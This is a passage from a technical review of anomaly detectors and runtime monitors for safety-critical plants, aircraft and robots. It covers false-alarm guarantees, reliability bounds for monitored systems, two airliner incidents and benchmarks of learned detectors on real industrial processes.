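p-value = (number of set-aside scores at least as high as the new score + 1) / (n + 1),

and it raises an alarm if the p-value is at most α, the chosen false-alarm rate. If n is 999 and four of the set-aside samples score as high as the new one, the p-value is 0.005. That triggers an alarm if α is 1% but not if it is 0.1%.

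If the new sample is normal, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores. It therefore has at most a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. This argument doesn't depend on how the detector works, so the guarantee holds for a poor detector as well as a good one.

A low false-alarm rate requires a lot of data, because the p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of normal samples set aside. If the detector makes a decision every 30 seconds and engineers want only one false alarm in 1,250 hours, α must be one in 150,000. They must then set aside at least 149,999 normal samples, which is about 1,250 hours of data at the same 30-second interval. In general, they need at least as many hours of set-aside data as they want between false alarms.

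The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of samples that the engineers might have set aside, but a plant uses only one. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) developed a stricter guarantee that applies to the set in use. Hennhöfer and colleagues explain that the stricter guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, such as 90%, but makes the detector catch fewer anomalies.

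Bates and colleagues also proved that conformal p-values can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The software sorts the p-values of m samples from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × α/m, where α is the target rate. It then flags the first k samples. Hennhöfer and colleagues tried this on space shuttle data with a target rate of 20%. The detector caught 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false.

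This kind of control needs much more set-aside data when faults are rare. Suppose the software examines a year of samples, about 1.05 million, and only one is faulty. To flag only that sample with a target of 20%, the software needs its p-value to be at most one in five million, which requires about five years of set-aside data. A fault lasting an hour would affect 120 samples, and if all of them scored high enough, about 15 days of data would suffice.

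The guarantees require normal samples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Plant data usually aren't exchangeable, because successive readings resemble each other and equipment ages. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) proposes giving the set-aside scores different weights to keep the alarm rate at a desired level as conditions change. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a related weighting method and point out that it can't correct for conditions absent from the set-aside data, such as summer operation when all the data come from winter.

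### Anytime-valid tests

Even a guaranteed rate of 0.1% per sample allows about 1,050 false alarms a year. Anytime-valid tests instead limit the chance of any false alarm, however long monitoring lasts. They work like a series of bets that something has changed.

The gambler starts with a fortune of 1. In one version that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe, each new p-value p multiplies the fortune by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. When nothing is wrong, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair.

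A fortune in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value, a result called Ville's inequality. The monitor raises its alarm at that level. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row multiply the starting fortune by 125, which is enough to trigger the alarm, but a single one has little lasting effect.

This protection makes detection slower. The fortune tends to shrink during normal operation, and after one day of readings every 30 seconds, it would typically have fallen by a factor of more than 10^240. A fault that began then would take a very long time to detect. Practical versions therefore keep starting new bets, and Hennhöfer and colleagues include a version that preserves the guarantee. Each p-value must also be valid given all the earlier ones, and comparing readings with a fixed set of normal samples doesn't ensure this.

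Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, bet against a safety certificate rather than against a sample of normal data. The certificate is a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average doesn't rise from one step to the next. The bet gains when B rises and loses when B falls. If the alarm sounds when the bet has grown to 20 times its starting stake, a valid certificate will trigger a false alarm in at most 5% of runs. To limit the chance of any false alarm across 1,000 runs to 5%, engineers can raise the threshold to 20,000 times the stake, but the monitor then needs more evidence to detect a real problem.

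Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on a robot arm whose controller and certificate were both learned. They carried out 180 runs with faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 runs (46%). Stopping the arm at the alarm reduced this to 19 runs (11%). That result used a lower threshold early in each run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the constant threshold, 22% of the runs were still unsafe. In some runs the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up.

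An alarm can also be statistically correct but useless. In one simulated system, an added disturbance made the certificate invalid, and the monitor raised alarms in 47% of a million runs. None of those runs became unsafe, even without intervention. The alarms correctly detected the invalid certificate, but they count towards r in the break-even rule because stopping the system would have prevented no failure.

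Neither conformal prediction nor an anytime-valid test limits missed alarms, because both guarantees apply only when nothing is wrong. Even a detector that produced random numbers would satisfy the conformal guarantee. With α at 1%, it would flag about 1% of normal samples and 1% of faulty ones. Missed alarms can be a serious problem, as they were with Blakely's replayed readings, almost all of which escaped detection.

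In the break-even rule, a guaranteed false-alarm rate puts an upper limit on r but gives no information about h. It therefore limits the expected hourly cost of spurious trips to c₂ times the upper limit on r, however few faults the detector catches. Engineers need evidence from real or simulated faults to show that the detector is worth that cost.

### A measured trade-off in runway detection

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) measures the trade-off between false alarms and caught faults in monitoring a neural network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The monitored system is itself learned, not a verified controller, but the study shows how quickly false alarms can accumulate.

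The first of three monitors checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the range the system was designed for. The second rejects images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges is extreme compared with the training images. The third rejects internal network values unlike those that accompanied correct detections in training.

The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen. Dario and colleagues counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. The safety gain is the share of all images that the network got wrong and the monitors rejected. The residual hazard is the share that the network got wrong and the monitors accepted, and the availability cost is the share that the network got right but the monitors rejected. The last column follows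 from the other figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Good images lost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 3.5 |
| Image appearance | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 3.7 |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 1.7 |
| Position and internal values | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 2.7 |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 3.2 |

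Together, the monitors caught about half the errors but also rejected almost a third of all images even though their results were correct. When added to the other two, the appearance monitor caught errors in another 2.3% of images but rejected another 10.8% that were good, or 4.7 good images for each extra error caught. By the break-even rule, that monitor is worth adding only if an error does more than 4.7 times as much harm as rejecting a good image. Rejecting a good image may do little harm, since a landing aircraft can take another one, but the study treated every image separately. Dario and colleagues concluded that availability was still too low for safety-critical systems.

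They also tested the monitors on images they deliberately degraded, and the results show the effect of the base rate. With mild random noise, the network was wrong on 32% of the images. The appearance monitor rejected practically every image, losing about two good ones for each error it caught. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82%. The monitor again rejected everything, but lost only about one good image for every four errors it caught.

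The trade-off would be far worse with a more reliable network. If the network were wrong on only one image in 10,000, and the three monitors caught errors and rejected good images at the same rates as in the first test, they would reject about 8,000 good images for each error they caught.

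## Can an unverified monitor make a reliable system less safe?

The break-even rule needs two figures, the detector's false-alarm rate and the share of dangerous failures it catches. Operators can measure the false-alarm rate within weeks. The catch rate is much harder to measure on a reliable plant, because it has few failures to count. Engineers who must justify a system before it runs must therefore work out what they can prove about the system when the monitor makes errors.

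A monitor can make a system less safe. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines a monitor's safety gain as the system's safety with the monitor minus its safety without it. The gain ranges from −1 to 1 and is negative when the monitor's interventions do more harm than good.

### Failures of omission and commission

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) starts with the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, which has two protection systems, or channels. Either can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, and its target was to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler.

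A failure of omission (Type 1) is a failure to act when action is needed, and a failure of commission (Type 2) is an action when none is needed. At Sizewell B, an omission occurs only if both channels fail to act, but either channel can cause a commission on its own. Adding a second channel therefore makes omissions rarer but may make commissions more common.

How much rarer is difficult to say. If each of two channels fails on one demand in 1,000, it is tempting to multiply and claim one failure in a million. Experiments with separately developed programs don't support this, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on no others. Each channel still fails on one demand in 1,000. But both fail together on one hard demand in 100, which is one demand in 10,000, or a hundred times as often as multiplication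 suggests. In general,

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where p_A and p_B are the channels' overall failure probabilities and θ_A and θ_B are their failure probabilities on a particular demand. The covariance is positive when the same demands tend to be hard for both channels, and engineers seldom know its value.

### A channel that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by making a different kind of claim about the simpler channel. They call a channel perfect if it would never suffer a critical failure, however long it ran. Nobody can be certain that a channel is perfect, so they call the simpler one "possibly perfect" and now use p_B for the probability that it is imperfect. A proof of correctness is strong evidence of perfection but doesn't guarantee it, because the specification itself may be wrong. They consider values of p_B between one in 100 and one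 in 10,000 credible.

If channel B is perfect, the system can't fail by omission. If B is imperfect, they assume the worst, which is that it fails every time channel A does. This gives

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, use two urns to explain why the probability that A fails on a demand can be multiplied by the probability that B is flawed. The first urn contains every demand the plant might face, with black balls for those that A can't handle. The second contains every program that B's developers might have produced, with black balls for the flawed ones. The two draws are independent, so the probability of drawing two black balls is the product of the separate probabilities. This reasoning doesn't hold when engineers claim only that both channels seldom fail, because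 both channels then face the same draw from the first urn, and one hard demand can make both fail.

The independence is conditional on knowing p_A and p_B. In practice both are partly matters of judgement, and an assessor who sees A fail in testing may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add an allowance, C, for causes common to the two. In their example C is one in 100,000, A fails on one demand in 1,000, and B has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect. The limit is then about two failures in 100,000 demands, half of it from C.

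### The bounds for a monitored system

An aircraft can't shut down in flight, so designers sometimes use a monitored architecture, in which an operational channel performs all the required functions and a monitor can only raise an alarm. After an alarm, other systems ignore the operational channel and have to make up for its loss. Littlewood and Rushby propose a very simple, formally verified monitor that tests properties from the safety case, the structured argument that the whole system is safe enough.

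A Type 1 failure now means that the operational channel violates a safety requirement and the monitor doesn't detect it. A Type 2 failure means that the monitor raises an alarm needlessly. The bounds are rates per hour:

Type 1 failure rate ≤ M₁ + F_A × P_B1

Type 2 failure rate ≤ M₂ + F_B2|np × P_B2

The symbols have these meanings:

- F_A is the rate at which the operational channel fails, leaving out the failures counted in M₁.
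- P_B1 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect with respect to omissions, so that there is at least one failure it would miss.
- M₁ is the rate of Type 1 failures caused by mechanisms that the channel and the monitor share, such as a common sensor.
- P_B2 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect with respect to commissions, so that at least one harmless situation would set it off.
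- F_B2|np is the monitor's false-alarm rate if it is imperfect in that respect ("np" stands for "not perfect").
- M₂ is the rate of Type 2 failures caused by shared mechanisms.

With c₁ and c₂ as the costs of the two types of failure,

risk per hour ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F_A × P_B1) + c₂ × (M₂ + F_B2|np × P_B2).

The monitor reduces the risk of omissions but creates a risk of false alarms. If P_B1, the probability that the monitor is imperfect with respect to omissions, is one in 1,000, that is low enough to remove most of them. But if false alarms have serious consequences, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that P_B2, the corresponding probability for false alarms, may have to be as low as one in a million. This requirement can be relaxed if testing shows that even an imperfect monitor would raise few false alarms.

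### A learned detector in the same bounds

Littlewood and Rushby did not consider learned detectors, so applying their model to one is an inference. A typical learned detector has known errors in both directions, which makes P_B1 and P_B2 both equal to 1. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) likewise considers a neural network unlikely to achieve "possible perfection", because there are so many known ways to fool one. The bounds become

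Type 1 failure rate ≤ M₁ + F_A

Type 2 failure rate ≤ M₂ + F_B2|np.

The first is the failure rate of the system with no monitor, so engineers can claim no credit for the detector. The second includes the detector's entire false-alarm rate.

The table applies the bounds to the earlier system with one dangerous failure per million hours, where one such failure counts as being as bad as 1,000 spurious trips. The learned detector raises 0.12 false alarms per hour. For the formal monitor, P_B1 and P_B2 are both one in 1,000, and F_B2|np is one false alarm per 1,000 hours. The table leaves out shared mechanisms.

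| Upper limits per million hours | Type 1 failures | Type 2 failures | Risk, in spurious trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Formal monitor | 0.001 | 1 | 2 |
| Learned detector | 1 | 120,000 | 121,000 |

These are limits on what engineers can prove, and a detector can do much better than its limit. The Type 1 bound assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every failure, but the earlier detector caught 80% of them. On the system that fails once in 100 hours, the hourly loss without the detector is 10 spurious trips. With the detector, the bound is 10.12, but the expected loss is only 2.12. An engineer who relied on the bound alone would reject a detector that removes almost four fifths of the losses.

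For the reliable system, by contrast, giving the monitor full credit for the failures it caught would lower the figure only from 121,000 to 120,200, because false alarms make up nearly all of it.

The controller's own proof can't replace a perfect monitor, because it doesn't cover the broken operating assumptions that the detector is there to catch.

A learned monitor can be verified. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes how to learn a monitor and then check it against a probabilistic model of the system, in which only certain observations are visible and the true state is hidden. The check searches all observation sequences up to a chosen length for missed alarms and false alarms. If it finds none, engineers can argue for values of P_B1 and P_B2 below 1, though only as far as they trust the model.

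*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that, like the one from Cao and colleagues, guarantees only a limit on false alarms. That guarantee limits the Type 2 rate even when P_B2 is 1, but it doesn't improve the Type 1 bound.

### Evidence that would earn the detector credit

Before engineers can claim credit for a learned detector, they need to know what share of failures it misses. The Type 1 rate is M₁ + F_A × (1 − h), where h is the share of failures it catches in time. Setting P_B1 to 1 means assuming that h is zero.

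To show directly, with 95% confidence, that a detector misses fewer than one in ten failures, it would have to catch 29 in a row. A plant that fails once in 114 years would take about 3,300 years to produce that many failures, although a thousand identical plants would produce them in a little over three years.

Engineers can inject faults instead, but then the result depends on how closely these resemble real ones. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) includes this difference in a bound on the missed-alarm probability:

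P(missed alarm) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV.

Here δ is the miss rate chosen during calibration and n is the number of calibration examples. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between any event's probability in calibration and its probability in real operation. With δ at 5% and 99 examples, the bound is 6% if real faults are distributed exactly like the calibration faults, and 36% if TV is 0.3. Engineers can't measure TV well until they have seen a fair number of real faults.

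The detector may also be weakest in the same situations as the controller, and any improvement to the controller can change how much their weaknesses overlap. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a vehicle with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor. Training the controller further could make the monitor less effective. In some cases the controller's behaviour became safer but the vehicle as a whole became less safe.

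Suppose a controller causes 100 dangerous situations a year and the monitor catches 90, leaving 10 accidents. After retraining, the controller causes only 20, but they are less obvious and the monitor catches 5, leaving 15 accidents. Someone relying on the 90% catch rate measured before the retraining would have expected only 2.

Sharing data can also make the detector and controller fail together. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for analyzing whether a component and its guard could fail from a common cause, for example because they rely on similar input data. In the water tank, the detector and the controller read the same level sensor. Failures that mislead both belong in M₁, and a better detection algorithm won't remove them.

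Some models do count an imperfect monitor towards a system's safety. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, describes work by Kaczmarek that treats the monitor as a sensor with a measured miss rate, false-alarm rate and distribution of delays. Kaczmarek uses these measurements to derive a limit on the probability of failure over a fixed period. The limit holds only while the monitor's errors follow the measured rates, and an attacker can change the error rates by corrupting the monitor's inputs.

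### A false alarm during a stall

Conventional monitors, which are not learned, have produced both types of failure. Rushby's slides *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* use an incident on an Airbus A340 (registration G-VATL) as the example of a Type 1 failure and one on American Airlines Flight 903 as the example of a Type 2 failure.

Flight 903 was an Airbus A300 flying from Boston to Miami on 12 May 1997. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's letter *Safety Recommendation* (1998), the pilots believed the autothrottle was holding 210 knots. It wasn't engaged, and the aircraft slowed to about 170 knots after they levelled off at 16,000 feet. The stall warning sounded, and the aircraft rolled steeply left and right and dropped more than 3,000 feet. One passenger was seriously injured.

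The computers that drew the main cockpit displays also checked whether their incoming data were plausible. If the roll angle changed by more than 40 degrees a second, they restarted and tested themselves for several seconds, in case the data were wrong. Flight 903 was rolling faster than that, so the computers restarted even though the data were correct. The captain said the displays disappeared for 2 to 3 seconds, leaving only standby instruments for attitude, airspeed and altitude. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest".

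The NTSB attributed the accident to the crew's failure to maintain airspeed and then to use proper stall recovery techniques. The blank displays did not cause the stall, but the crew lost their main instruments while trying to recover, and the NTSB asked for a software change to prevent such resets during an upset.

Littlewood and Rushby describe the suspected fault as one in a data bus. They point out that the monitor did exactly what its designers had specified, so a proof that it met its specification would not have helped. The problem was the property it tested, because a fast roll is a poor sign of bad data when the aircraft is stalling. They use the term "fidelity" for how well a monitored property matches the event the monitor is meant to detect. Fidelity varies from one situation to another, so engineers have to measure it as a reliability and can't include it in the probability of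 perfection.

A learned detector has the same weakness, since it treats unusual data as a sign of a fault. Airbus told the NTSB that this was the first reported reset during an upset. Data from ordinary flights would include few rolls like this one, so a detector trained on that data could well have raised the same false alarm.

### A warning disregarded by design

On 8 February 2005, the airliner G-VATL was near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London when one of its four engines ran out of fuel. A few minutes later, a second engine began to lose power. The pilots opened valves to feed the engines from other tanks, the second engine recovered, and they landed in Amsterdam on three engines. None of the 311 people aboard was injured, according to a bulletin from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2005).

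The aircraft had enough fuel to reach London, but much of it was in the wrong tanks. The AAIB's *Aircraft Accident Report No 4/2007* (2007) traces the problem to the two computers that managed the fuel. The one in charge lost the outputs that controlled automatic transfers almost eight hours before the first engine failed. It also lost the data lines that should have carried warnings. The other computer probably had a lower health rating because of earlier faults, which would have kept it from taking over.

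A separate device, the fuel data concentrator, could produce its own low-fuel signal. The flight warning computer ignored that signal unless both fuel computers had failed. One of them was still sending data, so the pilots received no timely warning.

Littlewood and Rushby found no official explanation for this rule, but they suggest it was meant to avoid false alarms. A working fuel computer has more sensor data than the concentrator and can judge the fuel level more accurately. If they are right, a precaution against failures of commission caused a failure of omission. The rule also made the backup warning depend on the health of the system it was backing up, which is the kind of shared mechanism that M₁ represents.

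False alarms may have hidden the problem in another way. The AAIB found that fault messages about the fuel computers were common, because two processes inside each computer ran on unsynchronised clocks and sometimes disagreed. Crews no longer had to log a single failure if a reset cleared it in flight.

The AAIB recommended that the concentrator's signal always trigger a warning, and that regulators require low-fuel warnings to be independent of the fuel control system. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks. A monitor that checked for uneven distribution could have raised an alarm much earlier in the flight, and they think it would be unlikely to cause false alarms.

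### Limiting what an alarm can do

Engineers may be unable to prove much about a learned detector, but they can decide what happens when it raises an alarm. In the risk formula, this means lowering c₂ instead of P_B2. Littlewood and Rushby similarly argue that a conventional monitor's false alarms must be rarer when they can do more harm. An alarm from a fuel monitor would normally lead pilots to work through a troubleshooting procedure, so a modest claim about the monitor is enough, while the automatic reset on Flight 903 needed a much stronger claim.

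The simplest way to limit the detector is to make it an advisory monitor. This lowers h because some failures develop too quickly for anyone to respond, as in the case of the unconscious F-16 pilot.

Another option is to let the detector take only actions that are easy to reverse. The tank's detector might be allowed to stop the pump for ten seconds before the controller takes over again. With the published dimensions, a pause that starts at 30 cm harmlessly lowers the water to about 24 cm, but one that starts at 12 cm lowers it to about 8 cm, below the permitted minimum of 10 cm. The reset on Flight 903 was also reversible, and the displays came back within seconds, but the pilots needed them during that time.

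A verified gate deals with this by checking each of the detector's commands against the current state. For the tank, the gate could allow a ten-second pause only when the level is at least 15 cm. A pause that starts at 15 cm ends at about 11 cm, and the gate then refuses another until the controller has refilled the tank to 15 cm. Even a detector that raised alarms constantly couldn't push the level below 10 cm, though it could still keep the tank much emptier than the operator wants.

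The gate is a Simplex decision module applied to the monitor's commands. Zheng and colleagues describe such designs as separating a learned controller's capability from its authority, because the controller can propose any command, but the command takes effect only while the run-time assurance allows it. The same separation works for a learned monitor.

The gate also depends on assumptions, including that the level sensor is accurate. If the sensor froze at 12 cm while the tank was filling, the controller would keep pumping. The detector might detect that the reading had stopped rising and signal the pump to stop, but the gate would block the signal because 12 cm is below its limit. The tank would then overflow despite a correct alarm. To prevent this, the gate needs a second level sensor, such as a float switch near the top of the tank, that permits a pause whatever the main sensor reads.

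## How well do learned detectors work on real industrial plants?

The break-even rule requires an estimate of h, the share of dangerous failures that a detector catches in time. For about thirty years, researchers tested detectors for chemical plants mostly on one simulated plant, where nearly every method looked good. Many methods have scored much lower in recent tests on real plants, and the results conflict on whether neural networks or older statistical methods cope better. These real plants are conventionally engineered, not formally verified.

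### The Tennessee Eastman simulator

The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, and researchers can inject about 20 standard faults. It became the usual test because it is freely available and companies keep most real plant data secret.

In their 2023 benchmark, Hartung and colleagues compared 27 neural methods on it. They used the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of faulty samples that a detector flags. If TP is the number of faulty samples flagged, FN the number missed and FP the number of normal samples flagged, then

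F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP).

A perfect detector scores 1, and all 27 methods scored above 0.90. One of them, a network the researchers had deliberately left untrained, scored 0.93 and came eleventh overall.

A high F1 is easy to reach when most samples are faulty. If a is the share of faulty samples, a detector that flags every sample has an F1 of 2a / (1 + a). When seven eighths of the samples are faulty, that is 0.9333. Eight of the 27 methods, including the untrained network, scored exactly 0.9333, so they may have been flagging almost everything.

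### The same methods on a distillation plant

Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, tested 30 methods, 26 neural and 4 classical, on the simulator and on a small distillation plant at the Technical University of Munich. The plant has 34 sensors and actuators and ran with water, a butanol–water mixture or an ether mixture. Its faults included clogging, overheating, instrument malfunctions and operator errors, and the researchers induced some that didn't occur naturally. Each method had up to 24 hours of computing time, including the search for good settings.

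The table draws on the results for each method in the paper's Supporting Information (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026). The last column is calculated from the formula above.

| Data | Faulty share of test samples | Average F1 | Best neural F1 | Best classical F1 | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | – | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.86 | – |
| Water | 25% | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
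| Butanol and water | 41% | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Ether mixture | 36% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

On the butanol data, the average method scored lower than a detector that flags everything. The comparison is rough, because Hartung and colleagues used a version of F1 that measures how well flagged periods overlap with faulty ones. Even so, many of these methods seem to have learned little that would help an operator.

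Hartung and colleagues give three reasons for the drop. Faults in the simulator begin as sudden, lasting steps, while real ones usually develop gradually and at first look like ordinary variation. Sensor noise is 5 to 20 times higher in the real plant than in the simulator. The plant's feedback control partly hides faults, as it did with the tank's biased sensor. A detector also has to allow for faults that take 10 to 60 minutes to develop. Waiting longer makes detection more reliable but delays the alarm.

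### Did the neural methods win?

Hartung and colleagues concluded that neural methods consistently outperformed classical ones on the real data. But according to the February 2026 abstract of the *Supporting Information* for the same benchmark, simple techniques such as PCA often match or outperform more complex models.

Both descriptions have some support. A neural method had the best F1 score on every mixture. However, the paper's summary compares an average of 0.562 for the best single classical method with 0.624 for the neural methods, a figure calculated by picking the best neural method for each mixture. The best single neural method averaged 0.590, a much smaller lead, and it was the best of 26 candidates, compared with 4 for the classical methods.

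The result also depends on the measure. The classical group had the highest average area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds. Its average was 0.384, and the next group's was 0.364.

An engineer would also have to choose a neural method, and simulator results are a poor guide. The recurrent forecaster that had the best average F1 on the real plant ranked 28th of 30 on the simulator. The top method on the simulator also came first on the ether mixture, but only 23rd on the butanol data.

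It is hard to tell from these scores how often a detector would raise false alarms in daily use. Suppose a detector flags 60% of the faulty samples in the water data and 20% of the normal ones. Its F1 would be 0.55 by the ordinary formula, slightly above the best score in the table. With a reading every 30 seconds, it would also flag 576 normal samples a day.

### One set of disturbances on two processes

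In the October 2026 study, Blakely fixed the false-positive rate in advance at 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day for a detector that scores every sample. Blakely also applied the same kinds of disturbance to the Tennessee Eastman simulator, which has 53 channels of measurements and commands, and to a working sodium test loop, which has 143. In earlier comparisons each plant had its own faults, so a detector might have done worse on the real plant simply because its faults were harder to find.

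Each detector trained on unaltered data from one process. Blakely then altered copies of that process's recordings and counted how many altered samples the detector flagged. The nine disturbances came from an analysis of how control of the facility could go wrong. Two need equipment that the simulated plant doesn't have, so Blakely could apply only seven to both processes.

To make the disturbances comparable, Blakely scaled them to each channel's permitted range. If ℓ is the bottom of the range and S its width, the altered value is

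x = ℓ + S × b,

where b is a random number that normally lies between 0 and 1. There are four severity tiers, which differ in how b is spread. Tier 1 copies the channel's normal variation. Tier 2 has a standard deviation of about a sixth of the range, which for one simulator channel is about three times the normal variation. Tier 3 concentrates the values near the limits, and tier 4 can go past them.

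The main results are for tier 2, where the values are often unusual but stay within the permitted range, so a simple limit alarm can't catch them. The limit alarm Blakely tested raised no false alarms on the real plant, but it caught almost nothing for most disturbances, even at tier 3.

The 11 detectors belong to four families. The classical family has Hotelling's T², PCA reconstruction, change-point detection and isolation forest, which scores a sample by how few random splits are needed to separate it from the others. The neural family has an autoencoder and a recurrent forecaster. The third family has two detectors that check statistical relations between channels, and the fourth has three that learn a graph of which channels influence which.

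*Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Blakely, 2026) set out a plan for the study in April that listed eight detectors, but not T², PCA or isolation forest. These were added later. Without them, the study would have left out most of the family that did best.

The table gives the share of altered samples that the best detector in each family flagged at tier 2.

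| Disturbance | Real plant, classical | Real plant, neural | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several thermocouples shifted together | 100% | 12% | – | – |
| Sensors pinned outside their usual range | 100% | 10% | – | – |
| Artificial oscillation in flows | 6% | 1% | 100% | 34% |
| Small target changes that imitate an operator | 100% | 12% | 100% | 1% |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 100% | 1% | 100% | 90% |
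| Related instruments shifted together | 100% | 2% | 100% | 41% |
| Added noise and loss of precision | 100% | 0% | 100% | 79% |
| Old readings replayed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Slow drift with dropouts | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |

The classical family caught six of the seven disturbances completely on the simulator and seven of the nine on the real plant. The neural family caught about 90% or more on two disturbances in simulation, but no more than 12% on any disturbance on the plant. The flow oscillation was the only disturbance that the classical family caught easily in simulation but almost entirely missed on the plant. Blakely gives no cause for this.

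The causal-graph family caught two disturbances completely on the plant, but its detectors could read only 20 to 30 of the 143 channels because larger graphs took too long to compute. They couldn't catch changes in the other instruments. The rates for this family come from two of its three methods, because the third produced too few distinct scores to give a usable rate at 0.1%.

The detectors' ranking partly carried over from the simulator to the plant. At the 0.1% rate, about 22% of detector pairs swapped order, which Blakely describes as a positive but not statistically significant association. The ranking changed more between disturbances on the same process than between processes under the same disturbance. An engineer choosing a detector therefore needs to know what kinds of fault to expect at least as much as how the detector performed at another plant.

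### How far the figures can be trusted

The percentages are shares of samples, not incidents. A disturbed hour contains 120 samples, so a 12% rate means about 14 flags in an average disturbed hour, compared with about 0.1 in a normal one. An operator could easily notice that. But the rate would also be 12% if a detector flagged every sample in 12% of the disturbed hours and none in the others, and it would then miss most incidents. The figures therefore can't be used directly as h in the break-even rule.

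Blakely added the disturbances to recordings, so no controller responded to them. If someone alters a valve command in a running plant, the controller's reaction changes other readings. Those changes might reveal the disturbance, or the controller's correction might hide it. The attacks also followed fixed procedures and did not adapt to the detectors.

The comparison is also limited because one process is a chemical plant and the other a sodium loop. The lower rates may come partly from the sodium loop itself, not only from the difference between simulated and real processes. Blakely altered only temperatures, pressures, flows and levels, and the commands that affect them, which makes the two processes more comparable but doesn't remove the problem.

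The test hours also came from the period the detectors had trained on, although the training data contained only the unaltered version of those hours. This setup can test whether a detector can tell a disturbed hour from the same hour undisturbed, but not how it would perform next year, after equipment has aged. A large network can fit its training data more closely than a simple method can, so the overlap may have affected the detector families differently, though Blakely did not measure by how much.

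The neural detectors were probably also at a disadvantage. Blakely used one configuration for every process and never tried other settings for the networks. The autoencoder compressed each sample into four numbers, whether the sample came from 53 channels or 143, while PCA kept enough directions to account for 95% of the variance. In the chemical plant of Vyas and Mercangöz, that took about 23 directions for 42 variables, so four numbers may be far too few. In the distillation benchmark, which allowed time to tune each method, the neural methods did relatively better.

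### Combining detectors with different blind spots

One good detector isn't enough. Change-point detection, for example, misses constant shifts and frozen sensors. Blakely's version adds up how much a reading has changed since the last one, how much that change has itself changed, and how much recent readings vary. Suppose the tank's level readings are 30.0, 30.1 and 29.9 cm. Adding 4 cm to each gives 34.0, 34.1 and 33.9 cm. The changes are still +0.1 and −0.2 cm, so the score is the same. The only sign of the shift is the jump when it begins, and a gradual shift wouldn't produce that jump.

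Blakely measured detector performance with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered sample scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the plant, change-point detection scored 0.500 on the constant shifts. On the frozen sensors, it scored about 0.44, while PCA reconstruction scored 1.000.

A detector chosen for its best average score might still miss some kinds of fault completely. In *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*, Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025) compared four detectors on data from a sodium test loop at Argonne National Laboratory. Across 15 attack scenarios, a somewhat different change-point detector had the best average AUC, 0.785, ahead of a recurrent network at 0.636 and an autoencoder at 0.580.

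The AUC can also make a detector look more useful than it is, because it covers every possible threshold, including many that would cause far too many false alarms. In the October study, the autoencoder had an AUC of about 0.97 on samples with pinned sensors. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the better of the two neural detectors flagged only 10% of those samples at tier 2.

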